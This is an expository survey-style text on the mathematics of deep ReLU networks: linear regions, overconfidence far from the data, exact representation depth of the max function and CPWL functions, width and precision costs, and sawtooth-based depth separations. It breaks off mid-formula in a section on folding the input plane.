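# What deep ReLU networks can represent, and how confident they are far from their training data

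## How a ReLU network divides its input space into flat pieces

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. It computes in layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. For a long time that function was usually an S-shaped curve. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a simpler function, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) credits a 2000 paper with the idea and a 2010 paper with its first use in neural networks, where experiments found it competitive with the S-shaped curves.

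ReLU is continuous and piecewise linear, so the function a ReLU network computes is also continuous and piecewise linear (CPWL). Finitely many polyhedra (flat-sided regions, possibly unbounded) cover the input space, and on each of them the function is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Most exact results about these networks start from this fact, and a little matrix algebra is enough to prove it.

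### From layers to an affine map

Let x be the input, a vector of d numbers, and set h₀ = x. Hidden layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and then hₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

with ReLU acting on each entry separately. The matrix Wₖ holds the layer's weights and the vector bₖ its biases; training chooses both. After n hidden layers, the output layer applies one last affine map and no ReLU, so f(x) = Wₙ₊₁hₙ + bₙ₊₁. The entries of a hidden layer are its units, or neurons. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is n, the number of hidden layers. (Papers disagree by one on depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give depth n + 1 to the same network.)

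Without the ReLUs the whole composition would collapse into a single affine map, however many layers it had. What ReLU adds is a switch. A unit is on at x when its entry of zₖ is positive and off otherwise, and the full record of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern at x. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write the pattern as a set of diagonal matrices. Let Dₖ have a 1 on its diagonal for each unit of layer k that is on, and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then ReLU(zₖ) = Dₖzₖ, and with two hidden layers

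f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out gives f(x) = Vx + a, where

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

For n hidden layers, V = Wₙ₊₁DₙWₙ⋯D₁W₁, and a is a sum with one term per layer, each of which is that layer's bias multiplied by the D and W matrices applied after it. The D matrices depend on x, so the formula is not affine over the whole input space. But they are the same for all inputs that share a pattern, so V and a are constant across those inputs.

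Stargalla and colleagues work through a small network with two inputs, x and y, no biases, and two hidden layers of three units each. The first layer's units receive x, y and −y. If x and y are both positive, the first two units are on, the third is off, and the layer outputs (x, y, 0). The second layer's weights turn this into (y − x, y, 0). If y is also larger than x, the second layer's first two units are on, and the output layer, with weights 1, −1 and 1, returns (y − x) − y = −x. The network is therefore linear on the wedge y > x > 0, with V = (−1, 0) and a = 0. If x is larger than y and both are still positive, the second layer's first unit switches off and the output becomes −y.

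### The shape of the regions

The inputs that share a pattern always form a polyhedron like that wedge. A first-layer unit is on or off according to the sign of an affine function of x, so each state confines x to a half-space, which is one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). With the first layer's states fixed, its output is affine in x, so the state of each second-layer unit also depends on the sign of an affine function of x and adds another half-space. The same argument applies to each later hidden layer. A pattern's inputs are therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden unit, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) also derives. Such an intersection is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*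 (2019) proves convexity by the same layer-by-layer induction for piecewise-linear activations in general.

Some patterns of on and off units don't occur for any input. Three units with a two-dimensional input have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions. In an example from Huchette and colleagues, no input turns all three units off.

A linear region here is a full-dimensional polyhedron belonging to one activation pattern. Stargalla and colleagues found six inequivalent definitions in the literature, and the count depends on the definition even in their six-unit network. That network has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only along a ray, so it has five full-dimensional regions. Merging neighbouring regions with the same formula leaves four pieces if every piece must be convex. Without that requirement it leaves three, one for each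 formula the network computes (0, −x and −y). Defining regions by activation pattern gives a somewhat higher count, but it keeps every region convex, which is the property that matters for following an input out to infinity.

A first-layer unit divides the input space along a hyperplane, while a later unit divides it along a surface that bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because one of the later unit's inputs changes there between an affine function and zero. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has three units in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer units' three lines divide the plane into seven regions. The second-layer unit's boundary is a closed ring of six segments around the middle region, so it splits each of the other six regions in two and brings the total to thirteen.

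Crossing a face from one region to the next switches exactly one unit on or off, barring coincidences among the weights. The two regions' affine formulas agree on the face because the function is continuous. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost every choice of weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's depth and width. So in a network with far more units than inputs, most of the inequalities that define a typical region are redundant. In their experiments with trained networks, regions containing data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

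### Which components keep the pieces flat

Practical networks also use components other than fully connected layers, and many of these keep the network affine on each piece. Convolution, the sliding filter of image networks, is an affine map whose matrix has a special form. A residual connection adds a layer's input back to its output, possibly after a linear map Sₖ, which changes the factor DₖWₖ in the formula for V to DₖWₖ + Sₖ. Average pooling replaces a patch of values by its mean, which is affine. Max pooling copies the largest value in the patch, so the pattern must also record which entry was largest, and each of the other entries adds one linear inequality. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of zero, so that constant replaces the zeros on the diagonal of Dₖ. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) gives the affine formulas for whole convolutional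 and residual networks.

Several components of newer networks break this piecewise-flat structure. GELU is tΦ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It approaches ReLU for large positive and negative t but curves in between. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) proposed several variants for language models, including SwiGLU, which computes two affine functions of the input, applies the curve t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) to one, and multiplies the results entry by entry. The multiplication changes the structure more than the curve does. The paper also tested a version with ReLU in place of the curve, and even that version is quadratic on each piece. With a single input, weights of 1 and no biases, it returns x² for positive x, and no finite set of flat pieces stays close to x² for all positive x.

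Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, usually with a small constant ε added under the square root. If a vector with mean zero and variance s² is multiplied by t, layer normalisation turns each nonzero entry c into ct/√(s²t² + ε). This expression flattens gradually as t grows and is not linear in t on any interval, so layer normalisation is not piecewise linear.

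Attention, the component with which transformers mix information between positions in a sequence, cannot be CPWL because its slope has no upper bound, whereas a CPWL function has finitely many pieces and hence a steepest one. Attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on dot products between them. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove that the slope is unbounded in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In the one-dimensional case of their proof, m positions hold one number each, and position i holds 0. All m weights for that position are then equal, and its output responds to a change in its own input at the rate 1/m + cσ², where c is a constant that the learned weights determine and σ² is the variance of the m inputs. As the other inputs move further apart, the rate grows in size without limit. The slope does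 stay finite within any bounded set of inputs, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, but this does not limit the slope for inputs arbitrarily far away.

The exact theory therefore doesn't cover large language models. They use attention, and many of the open ones, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, also use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). The theorems apply fully to the ReLU classifiers common in image recognition.

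### From scores to confidence

A classifier for K classes has K outputs, one raw score per class, and these scores are its logits. The softmax function turns logits f₁, …, f_K into positive numbers that add up to 1 by giving class k the value

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

The classifier predicts the class with the largest softmax probability, and that probability is its confidence. For logits 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives softmax probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the confidence is 0.844. These numbers are called probabilities by convention, but the formula does not guarantee that the prediction has an 84.4% chance of being correct.

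Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Confidence therefore depends on the logit gaps, where each gap is the highest logit minus a competing one. In this example, the gap is 2 for the second class and 3 for the third. Doubling all three logits doubles the gaps, which raises the confidence to 0.980 without changing the prediction. When all K logits are equal, confidence is at its minimum of 1/K.

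Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the decision region of class k, the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class, is the set where fₖ is at least as large as every other logit (up to tie-breaking). Inside a single linear region these comparisons are linear inequalities, so a decision region is a union of finitely many polyhedra. Confidence is not a piecewise-linear function of the input, because softmax is curved.

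### The tent network

One input and three ReLUs are enough to see all of this at work. Let

g(x) = 10·ReLU(x + 1) − 20·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(x − 1).

This network has one hidden layer of three units. Its first-layer weights are all 1, its biases are 1, 0 and −1, and its output weights are 10, −20 and 10. As x increases, the units switch on in turn at −1, 0 and 1, so only four of the eight conceivable on/off patterns occur.

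| Inputs | Units on | V | a | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 < x ≤ 0 | first | 10 | 10 | 10x + 10 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | first and second | −10 | 10 | −10x + 10 |
| x > 1 | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, between 0 and 1, V is 10 − 20 = −10, and a is 10·1 − 20·0 = 10. The graph is a tent of height 10 over the interval from −1 to 1, and it is flat on both sides.

The function g can also serve as the logit gap of a two-class classifier, with logits g(x) for the first class and 0 for the second. Softmax then gives the first class the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). At x = 0 the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. At x = 0.5 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993. Everywhere outside [−1, 1] the gap is 0 and the confidence is exactly 0.5, the lowest a two-class classifier can have.

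The first and last rows of the table describe outer regions, which are linear regions that extend to infinity. Every unit is off in the left region, while all three are on in the right region, where the gap is constant only because their slopes cancel (10 − 20 + 10 = 0).

Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. The tent is an exception because it violates the condition. How reasonable is the condition for trained networks, and what can a different model or training method do about the resulting confidence? Both questions depend on which functions ReLU networks can represent at a given depth and width, and on what anyone can prove about a particular network, near its data or far away.

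## Which functions can be represented exactly, and with how many layers

Every ReLU network computes a CPWL function, and for every CPWL function there is a ReLU network that equals it at every input. One hidden layer is enough to approximate the function on any bounded set, but equality everywhere is the relevant requirement for behaviour far from the data. For years, the best upper bound on the number of hidden layers needed for exact representation grew with the logarithm of the number of inputs, yet nobody could name a function that needed more than two. In October 2026, three preprints claimed that two hidden layers always suffice.

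### Why the maximum is the hardest case

The whole question comes down to one function, the maximum of a list of numbers. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that for any CPWL function f on d inputs there are affine maps A₁, …, Aₛ, each of which turns the input into d + 1 numbers, and signs σ₁, …, σₛ, each +1 or −1, such that

f(x) = σ₁ max(A₁(x)) + … + σₛ max(Aₛ(x)).

With a single input, each term is the larger of two affine functions. The tent function from the previous section has this form: g(x) = max(0, 10x + 10) − max(0, 20x) + max(0, 10x − 10).

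So anyone who can build a network for the maximum of d + 1 numbers can build one for every CPWL function on d inputs, at no extra depth. Place one copy of the maximum network per term side by side, merge each Aᵢ into the first layer's weights, and let the output layer do the adding and subtracting. The number of copies may be large. For a function with p different affine formulas, the best bound that Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, report is of the order of p^(d+1). In the other direction, max(0, x₁, …, x_d) is itself a CPWL function on d inputs, and it needs just as many layers as the maximum of d + 1 numbers. No CPWL function on d inputs needs more depth than this one. (From here on, n is the number of entries in a maximum, not a depth.)

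Two numbers need one hidden layer:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first two terms add up to x₁, and the third adds the amount, if any, by which x₂ exceeds x₁. The maximum of n numbers can be found by repeating this in rounds. The first hidden layer compares the numbers in pairs, the second compares the larger numbers from each pair, and so on, which takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers (the brackets mean rounding up). In 2018, Arora, Basu, Mianjy and Mukherjee combined this method with the 2005 theorem and concluded that ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough for every CPWL function on d inputs. For the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 greyscale image, ten hidden layers are enough.

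A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers exactly, as Mukherjee and Basu proved in 2017. Each hidden unit bends the function along a complete straight line, and the change of slope is the same all along that line. But max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, and none of them continues on the other side, so no sum of hidden units can produce it.

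### The tournament conjecture and its refutation

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that the tournament is optimal, so that computing the maximum of n numbers requires ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. Several groups then proved versions of this for restricted kinds of network. Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023) proved it for networks whose weights are all integers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) allowed fractions and showed that if some prime p divides none of the denominators, the network needs at least ⌈logₚ n⌉ hidden layers. Integers are the case p = 2. Decimal fractions have denominators built only from twos and fives, so p = 3 applies and the bound is ⌈log₃ n⌉.

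The full conjecture turned out to be false. Bakaev and colleagues found a formula for the maximum of five numbers that needs only two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

The simplest ingredient is Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄). Each Rᵢⱼ is the same maximum with one more candidate, xᵢ + xⱼ. The P terms contain the products of the first layer's comparisons:

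- P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄))
- P₂ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₂, x₃) + max(x₂, x₄))
- P₃ = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(x₃, x₁) + max(x₃, x₂))
- P₄ = max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄, max(x₄, x₁) + max(x₄, x₂))

Each of the nine terms is the larger of two quantities that a single hidden layer can compute, so two hidden layers are enough for each term, and the output layer combines them. For the numbers 5, 1, 2, 4 and 3, the P terms are 10, 6, 7 and 9, Q is 6, and the R terms, in the order of the formula, are 7, 9, 6 and 6. The P terms and Q add up to 38, and the R terms add up to 28. Half the difference is 5.

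The terms cancel this way for any five numbers. If x₁ is the largest, then P₁ = 2x₁, P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄, so only ½P₁ = x₁ remains. The cases where x₂, x₃ or x₄ is the largest follow by symmetry. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅. Five are added and four subtracted, which leaves one term, and half of it is x₅.

Unlike a tournament, this formula computes four quantities and then subtracts them. The subtraction is essential. Ordinary ReLU networks can represent every CPWL function on four inputs with two hidden layers, but input-convex networks, whose design rules out subtraction, cannot represent all the convex ones at any fixed depth, according to earlier results that Bakaev and colleagues cite.

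A tree of five-number maxima needs 2⌈log₅ n⌉ layers, or about 0.86 log₂ n, which is slightly fewer than the tournament needs. Bakaev and colleagues also found a better recursion, which needs ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1. They left the maximum of six numbers open in their paper, which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2026.

Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) soon settled that case. In *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, published in July 2026, they used a computer to find a two-layer representation of the maximum of twelve numbers. They fixed a family of two-layer blocks, each the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and looked for a weighted sum of blocks that equals the maximum. Reordering the inputs doesn't change their maximum, so they summed each block over all orderings. They then only had to check the identity for inputs sorted from smallest to largest,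 where the maximum is xₙ and every pairwise maximum is one of the coordinates. This gives a system of linear equations for the weights, which require all the bends to cancel and the remaining linear part to equal xₙ.

For six numbers, four of these summed blocks solve the system. For twelve, the search ran over about 12.3 million candidates and found a solution that uses 16,536 of them, and a separate program checked the identity in exact arithmetic. Thirteen numbers exceeded the available computing resources. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently reached eight by a similar search. (They credit Ruess and colleagues with ten numbers, not twelve, so the last two probably came in a revision of that preprint.)

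The twelve-number solution also lets deeper networks handle longer lists. Its first hidden layer computes only pairwise maxima. If we replace each of the twelve inputs with the maximum of a group of six numbers, each pairwise maximum becomes a maximum of twelve numbers, which another copy of the same network can compute. This substitution adds one hidden layer and multiplies the length of the list by six. The table gives the longest list that each construction can handle.

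| Hidden layers | Tournament | Recursion from five numbers | Recursion from twelve numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

All three columns still grow exponentially with depth, so depth grows with log n. Ruess and colleagues conjectured that two layers are enough for every n, the opposite extreme from the 2021 conjecture, but they thought current techniques could not prove any bound better than logarithmic. A proof of their conjecture followed about three months later.

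### Maxima as polytopes

*Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that every CPWL function of any number of inputs can be represented exactly by a ReLU network with two hidden layers. The proof works by translating functions into geometric shapes. If the function's coefficients are rational, the network's weights can be rational too.

The support function h_P of a polytope P, the convex hull of finitely many points, maps x to the largest dot product p·x over all points p in P. A corner of P always attains this maximum, so h_P is a maximum of linear functions, one per corner. The maximum of n numbers is the support function of the simplex whose corners are the n standard unit vectors, which is a segment for n = 2, a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4.

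A network's operations on support functions can be translated into operations on polytopes. Adding two support functions corresponds to taking the Minkowski sum of their polytopes, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. Taking the larger of two support functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of the polytopes' union. Subtraction has no direct geometric counterpart, but moving the negative terms of an identity to the other side removes the minus signs. All biases can be zero, because multiplying the inputs of a maximum by a positive number multiplies the maximum by the same number.

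One hidden layer produces terms like max(a·x, b·x), the support function of the segment from a to b. Sums of segments are called zonotopes, such as parallelograms and boxes. The second hidden layer can take the convex hull of two zonotopes. The depth question has therefore become whether adding and subtracting such hulls can produce a simplex of any dimension.

The hulls that Brunck and colleagues use are particularly simple. A paramid is the convex hull of one point γ, its apex, and a parallelepiped, which is a slanted box of any dimension. In three dimensions it is a pyramid over a parallelogram. Its support function is

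max(γ·x, max(a₁·x, b₁·x) + max(a₂·x, b₂·x) + …),

with the inner maxima in the first hidden layer and the outer one in the second.

The construction can cut a polytope into pieces without adding depth. If A and B together make up the polytope X, then h_X = h_A + h_B − h_C, where C is the cut face they share. Flat pieces, meaning those of lower dimension than the simplex, also add no depth, because their support functions reduce to maxima of fewer than n numbers, which the induction already covers.

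The tetrahedron shows how this works. Let its corners be 0 and the unit vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, so that its support function is max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃). Glue a paramid with apex e₃ onto the face with corners e₁, e₂ and e₃, choosing the base so that the two solids together form a triangular prism. The prism is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a segment, both of which are flat. The cutting rule then gives

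max(0, x₁, x₂, x₃) = max(0, x₁, x₂) + max(0, x₃) + max(x₁, x₂, x₃) − max(x₃, max(x₁, x₂) + max(0, x₃)).

The first two terms are the prism, the third is the shared triangle, and the last is the pyramid. At x = (1, 2, 3) the right-hand side is 2 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 3, which is correct. A tournament can also handle four numbers in two layers, so this identity saves no layers by itself, but it is the starting case for one of the two proofs in the paper.

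The other proof is more direct. It enlarges the simplex by a factor of n, moves its centre to the origin, and cuts it wherever a coordinate changes sign. For n = 3, this divides a triangle with nine times the original area into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. A parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so it needs only as many layers as flat pieces do. In general, the pieces with n − 1 positive coordinates are copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of flat pieces.

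The next step is to overlay the enlarged simplex with n!·2ⁿ⁻² paramids, some counted with a plus sign and some with a minus sign. The net count at a given point can be found by treating the point's coordinates as the steps of a walk, in every possible order. The signs cancel for all walks except those that rise whenever they are below a target level and fall whenever they are above it. The number of such walks depends only on how many of the point's coordinates are positive, so the net count is constant on each piece of the subdivision. Identities between such counts carry over to support functions. Since only the copies of the original simplex matter, the signed paramids add up to n! times its support function, apart from a sign and flat leftover pieces. Dividing by n! gives the maximum.

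The proof that starts from the tetrahedron works up one dimension at a time. The faces of the next simplex are copies of the one already built, and a solid is determined by its boundary if flat pieces are ignored. The next step is to fill in the boundary with paramids. Some boundaries can't be filled directly, but doubling each parallelepiped and cutting it back into copies removes the obstruction.

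This new result calls for some caution because it is still a preprint with no venue named, and AI models contributed substantially to both proofs. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out small cases and proposed the constructions behind the central lemmas of the direct proof, while ChatGPT models supplied the doubling trick, among other things. But Claude Code also translated the direct proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, and the authors compared the Lean definitions and statements with their own. The Lean proof covers the maximum function, and the 2005 theorem, which has several proofs, extends the result to all CPWL functions.

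The other two preprints, one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar and one by Zimmermann, are weaker confirmation than two independent proofs would be. Brunck and colleagues describe both as concurrent and say that both use constructions similar to their direct one. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, names an unpublished draft by members of that team as his inspiration, but his construction has a separate Lean check. An error in the result for the maximum now seems unlikely.

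### What two layers cost in width

Two layers suffice only if they may be extremely wide. Zimmermann's paper aims to reduce the width, and its Caterpillar Net computes the maximum of n numbers without any recursion. The first hidden layer compares every pair of inputs, which takes n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units, including a few that pass the inputs along. Almost every unit in the second layer computes an expression of the form

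ReLU(h(x) + ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xₖ − xₗ) + …),

where h is linear. The pairs come from the edges of a caterpillar, a tree consisting of a path with leaves attached to it. There are many such trees on n labels, and each of the n − 2 edges can appear inside a ReLU, appear as a plain linear term, or be absent. The second layer's width is therefore 2^O(n log n), meaning that its logarithm grows like n log n.

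Zimmermann gives an exact formula for both widths. For the tournament, three ReLUs per comparison give 3(n − 1) units in total.

| Numbers | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: all units | Caterpillar Net: first layer | Caterpillar Net: second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 314 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 37 | about 497 million |
| 16 | 4 | 45 | 137 | about 1.6 × 10²³ |

A function of 784 pixels requires 785 numbers, for which the formula gives a second-layer width that is about 2,500 digits long. Under the 2005 theorem, representing the function may then take a very large number of such networks in parallel. The construction also doesn't provide usable weights for large n. Zimmermann defines the output weights through an average over all bases of a huge function space, and says that extracting them is computationally intractable.

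The Caterpillar Net is certainly not the narrowest possible, since for four numbers its second layer has 314 units and the tournament's has three. At the learning-theory conference COLT in 2026, Safran used extremal graph theory to prove that the width of a two-layer network must grow at least quadratically with n. Lu (2026) sharpened this for the first layer, showing that it needs at least n(n − 1)/2 − ⌊4n/3⌋ units, where the brackets mean rounding down. For sixteen numbers that is 99 units, compared with the Caterpillar Net's 137. The first layer therefore needs nearly one unit for each pair of inputs and can't be made much narrower than the Caterpillar Net's.

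For the second layer, however, Zimmermann obtains no lower bound that grows with n, which leaves a gap between a constant and 2^O(n log n). A much smaller construction may exist, but unless someone finds one, the theorem shows what depth makes possible and is of little use for choosing an architecture.

### Weights that a computer can store

There is a second obstacle to using the two-layer theorem in practice, and unlike the width, it is proven. The theorem needs weights with particular denominators, but computers store weights as binary floating-point numbers. Every finite number in this format is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, so no denominator is divisible by three, and the bound of Averkov, Hojny and Merkert applies with p = 3. A network with floating-point weights therefore needs at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, even if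 it does all its arithmetic without rounding.

This bound allows two layers for up to nine numbers but requires three for ten. Ruess and colleagues make the same observation about decimal fractions. Their two-layer networks for ten, eleven and twelve numbers have rational weights, so those weights must include thirds or similar fractions.

The same reasoning gives the denominators that a two-layer network needs for longer lists. If p² is smaller than n, then ⌈logₚ n⌉ is at least three, so the prime p must divide some denominator. For 26 numbers, the denominators must include factors of two, three and five. Brunck and colleagues point out that, in general, all primes up to roughly √n must appear, so storing the weights takes on the order of √n bits of precision. Their construction needs at most polynomially many bits in n, so precision grows far more slowly than width.

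Floating-point weights still allow a shallower network than the tournament. The recursion of Bakaev and colleagues uses only denominators that are powers of two, so it works in floating point if the format has enough digits for the weights. It takes ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, at most one more than the lower bound. With floating-point weights, the hardest function of 784 pixels needs at least seven hidden layers, and eight always suffice. The tournament takes ten, and with unrestricted real weights the answer is two.

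A two-layer network that computes the maximum of ten numbers exactly stops being exact when its weights are rounded to the nearest floating-point values. By the lower bound, the rounded network cannot equal the maximum everywhere, so it makes an error at some input x. Like the exact network, it has no biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies its output, the true maximum and therefore the error by t. The error may be too small to notice near the origin, but it grows without limit along the ray through x.

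## How many linear pieces a network can have, and how many it has

Three preprints from October 2026 claim that two hidden layers are enough to represent every CPWL function exactly, but the networks they construct soon become too wide to build as the number of inputs grows. Depth matters much more when the number of units is limited, because an extra layer can multiply the number of linear regions made by earlier layers. Since about 2014, researchers have measured an architecture's expressive power by the largest number of regions it allows, but trained networks have far fewer regions than this maximum.

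### The sawtooth

The standard example has a single input. The tent map is the tent function from the first section, rescaled to have height 1 over the interval from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

The tent map T outputs values between 0 and 1, so a second tent map can take its output as input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and T(T(x)) traces the same tent in reverse. Two layers give two teeth, and each further layer doubles the number. A network with k hidden layers of three units each can apply the map k times, which gives a sawtooth Tₖ with 2ᵏ sloping pieces and a flat piece on either side.

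A single hidden layer needs at least 2ᵏ + 1 units to produce Tₖ, because Tₖ has 2ᵏ + 1 bends and, with one input, each unit adds at most one. For k = 20, that is more than a million units, compared with 60 in the deep network. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) proves that with one input and at least three units in every layer, the largest possible number of regions is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(n_L + 1), where L is the number of hidden layers and the n's are their widths. By this formula, two hidden layers of equal width need at least 1,024 units each to produce T₂₀, and four need at least 32 each.

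*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses a counting argument to show that a shallow network cannot even come close to the sawtooth. It labels the 2ᵏ points 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ and so on alternately 0 and 1, so the sawtooth equals the label at every point. A function with p affine pieces predicts 1 wherever its value is at least ½, and 0 elsewhere. It crosses the level ½ at most 2p − 1 times, so its prediction is constant on each of at most 2p stretches of the line. The stretches with only one or two points contain at most 4p points in total. In every stretch with three or more points, the labels alternate while the prediction stays the same, so at least a third of the predictions are wrong. The function therefore mislabels at least (2ᵏ − 4p)/3 points.

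For k = 10, a network with one hidden layer of 127 units has at most 128 pieces, so it mislabels at least 171 of the 1,024 points, or one in six. The sawtooth network labels every point correctly with 30 units. Telgarsky extended the argument in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this later lower bound also covers certain convolutional networks and boosted decision trees.

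This advantage comes with steep slopes, which are ±2ᵏ for the sawtooth. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that if we measure a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units, the size needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially at every depth and the benefit of depth disappears. The same paper gives an example of how much the number of teeth depends on the exact weights. If we lower the tent to a height a of at most ½, its output never reaches the falling half of the next tent, so each further layer only multiplies it by 2a. After k layers the result is a(2a)ᵏ⁻¹T(x), a single tooth however deep the network is.

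### From sawtooths to x²

*Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) uses the sawtooth to approximate smooth functions. Let fₘ be the function that equals x² at every multiple of 2⁻ᵐ from 0 to 1 and is a straight line between neighbouring multiples. Each line lies above the parabola, and over an interval of width h the gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is h²/4. Here h = 2⁻ᵐ, so the maximum error is 2⁻²ᵐ⁻².

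To get from fₘ₋₁ to fₘ, we halve the intervals. The function stays the same at the old grid points, and it drops by the old gap, 4⁻ᵐ, at each midpoint. The drop is equal in every interval because the parabola has the same curvature everywhere. So the correction has equal teeth, which makes it a multiple of Tₘ, and since f₀(x) = x,

fₘ(x) = x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − … − Tₘ(x)/4ᵐ.

For x = 0.3, the first three sawtooths are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so f₃(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375. The true square is 0.09, so the error is 0.00375, just within the bound of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039.

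A deep network already computes the sawtooths one after another, so it needs only one more unit per layer to carry the running total. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) uses three units per layer, since two are enough for the tent map when the input stays between 0 and 1. Nine layers, or 27 units, bring the error below one millionth. Over an interval of width h, even the best straight line approximation to x² has a maximum error of h²/8. A function with p affine pieces between 0 and 1 has at least one piece of width 1/p or more, so its maximum error is at least 1/(8p²). A network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 353 units for the same accuracy. For an error of 10⁻¹², the deep network needs 57 units and the shallow one more than 350,000.

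Adding a fixed number of extra layers doesn't close this gap. In *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017), Petersen and Voigtlaender show that at a fixed depth, the number of pieces along any line grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of units. At such a depth, the error in approximating x² also falls only as a power of the number of units, whereas it falls exponentially when the depth can increase.

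A network that can approximate squares can also approximate products, because xy = 2((x + y)/2)² − x²/2 − y²/2. Products can be used to build polynomials, which approximate smooth functions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this approach. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) obtains an error of order N⁻ᴸ for x² with a width of order N and a depth of order L, so each layer reduces the error by a larger factor in a wider network.

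### Folding a plane

With more than one input, the tent map becomes a fold in space. If you fold a sheet of paper several times, cut it once and unfold it, the cut appears in many places. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) uses the early layers of a network to fold the space and the last layer to cut it.

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of eight units. In the first layer, four units act on each input. An alternating sum of four ReLUs,

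ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 1) + 2·ReLU(t − 2) − 2·ReLU(t − 3),

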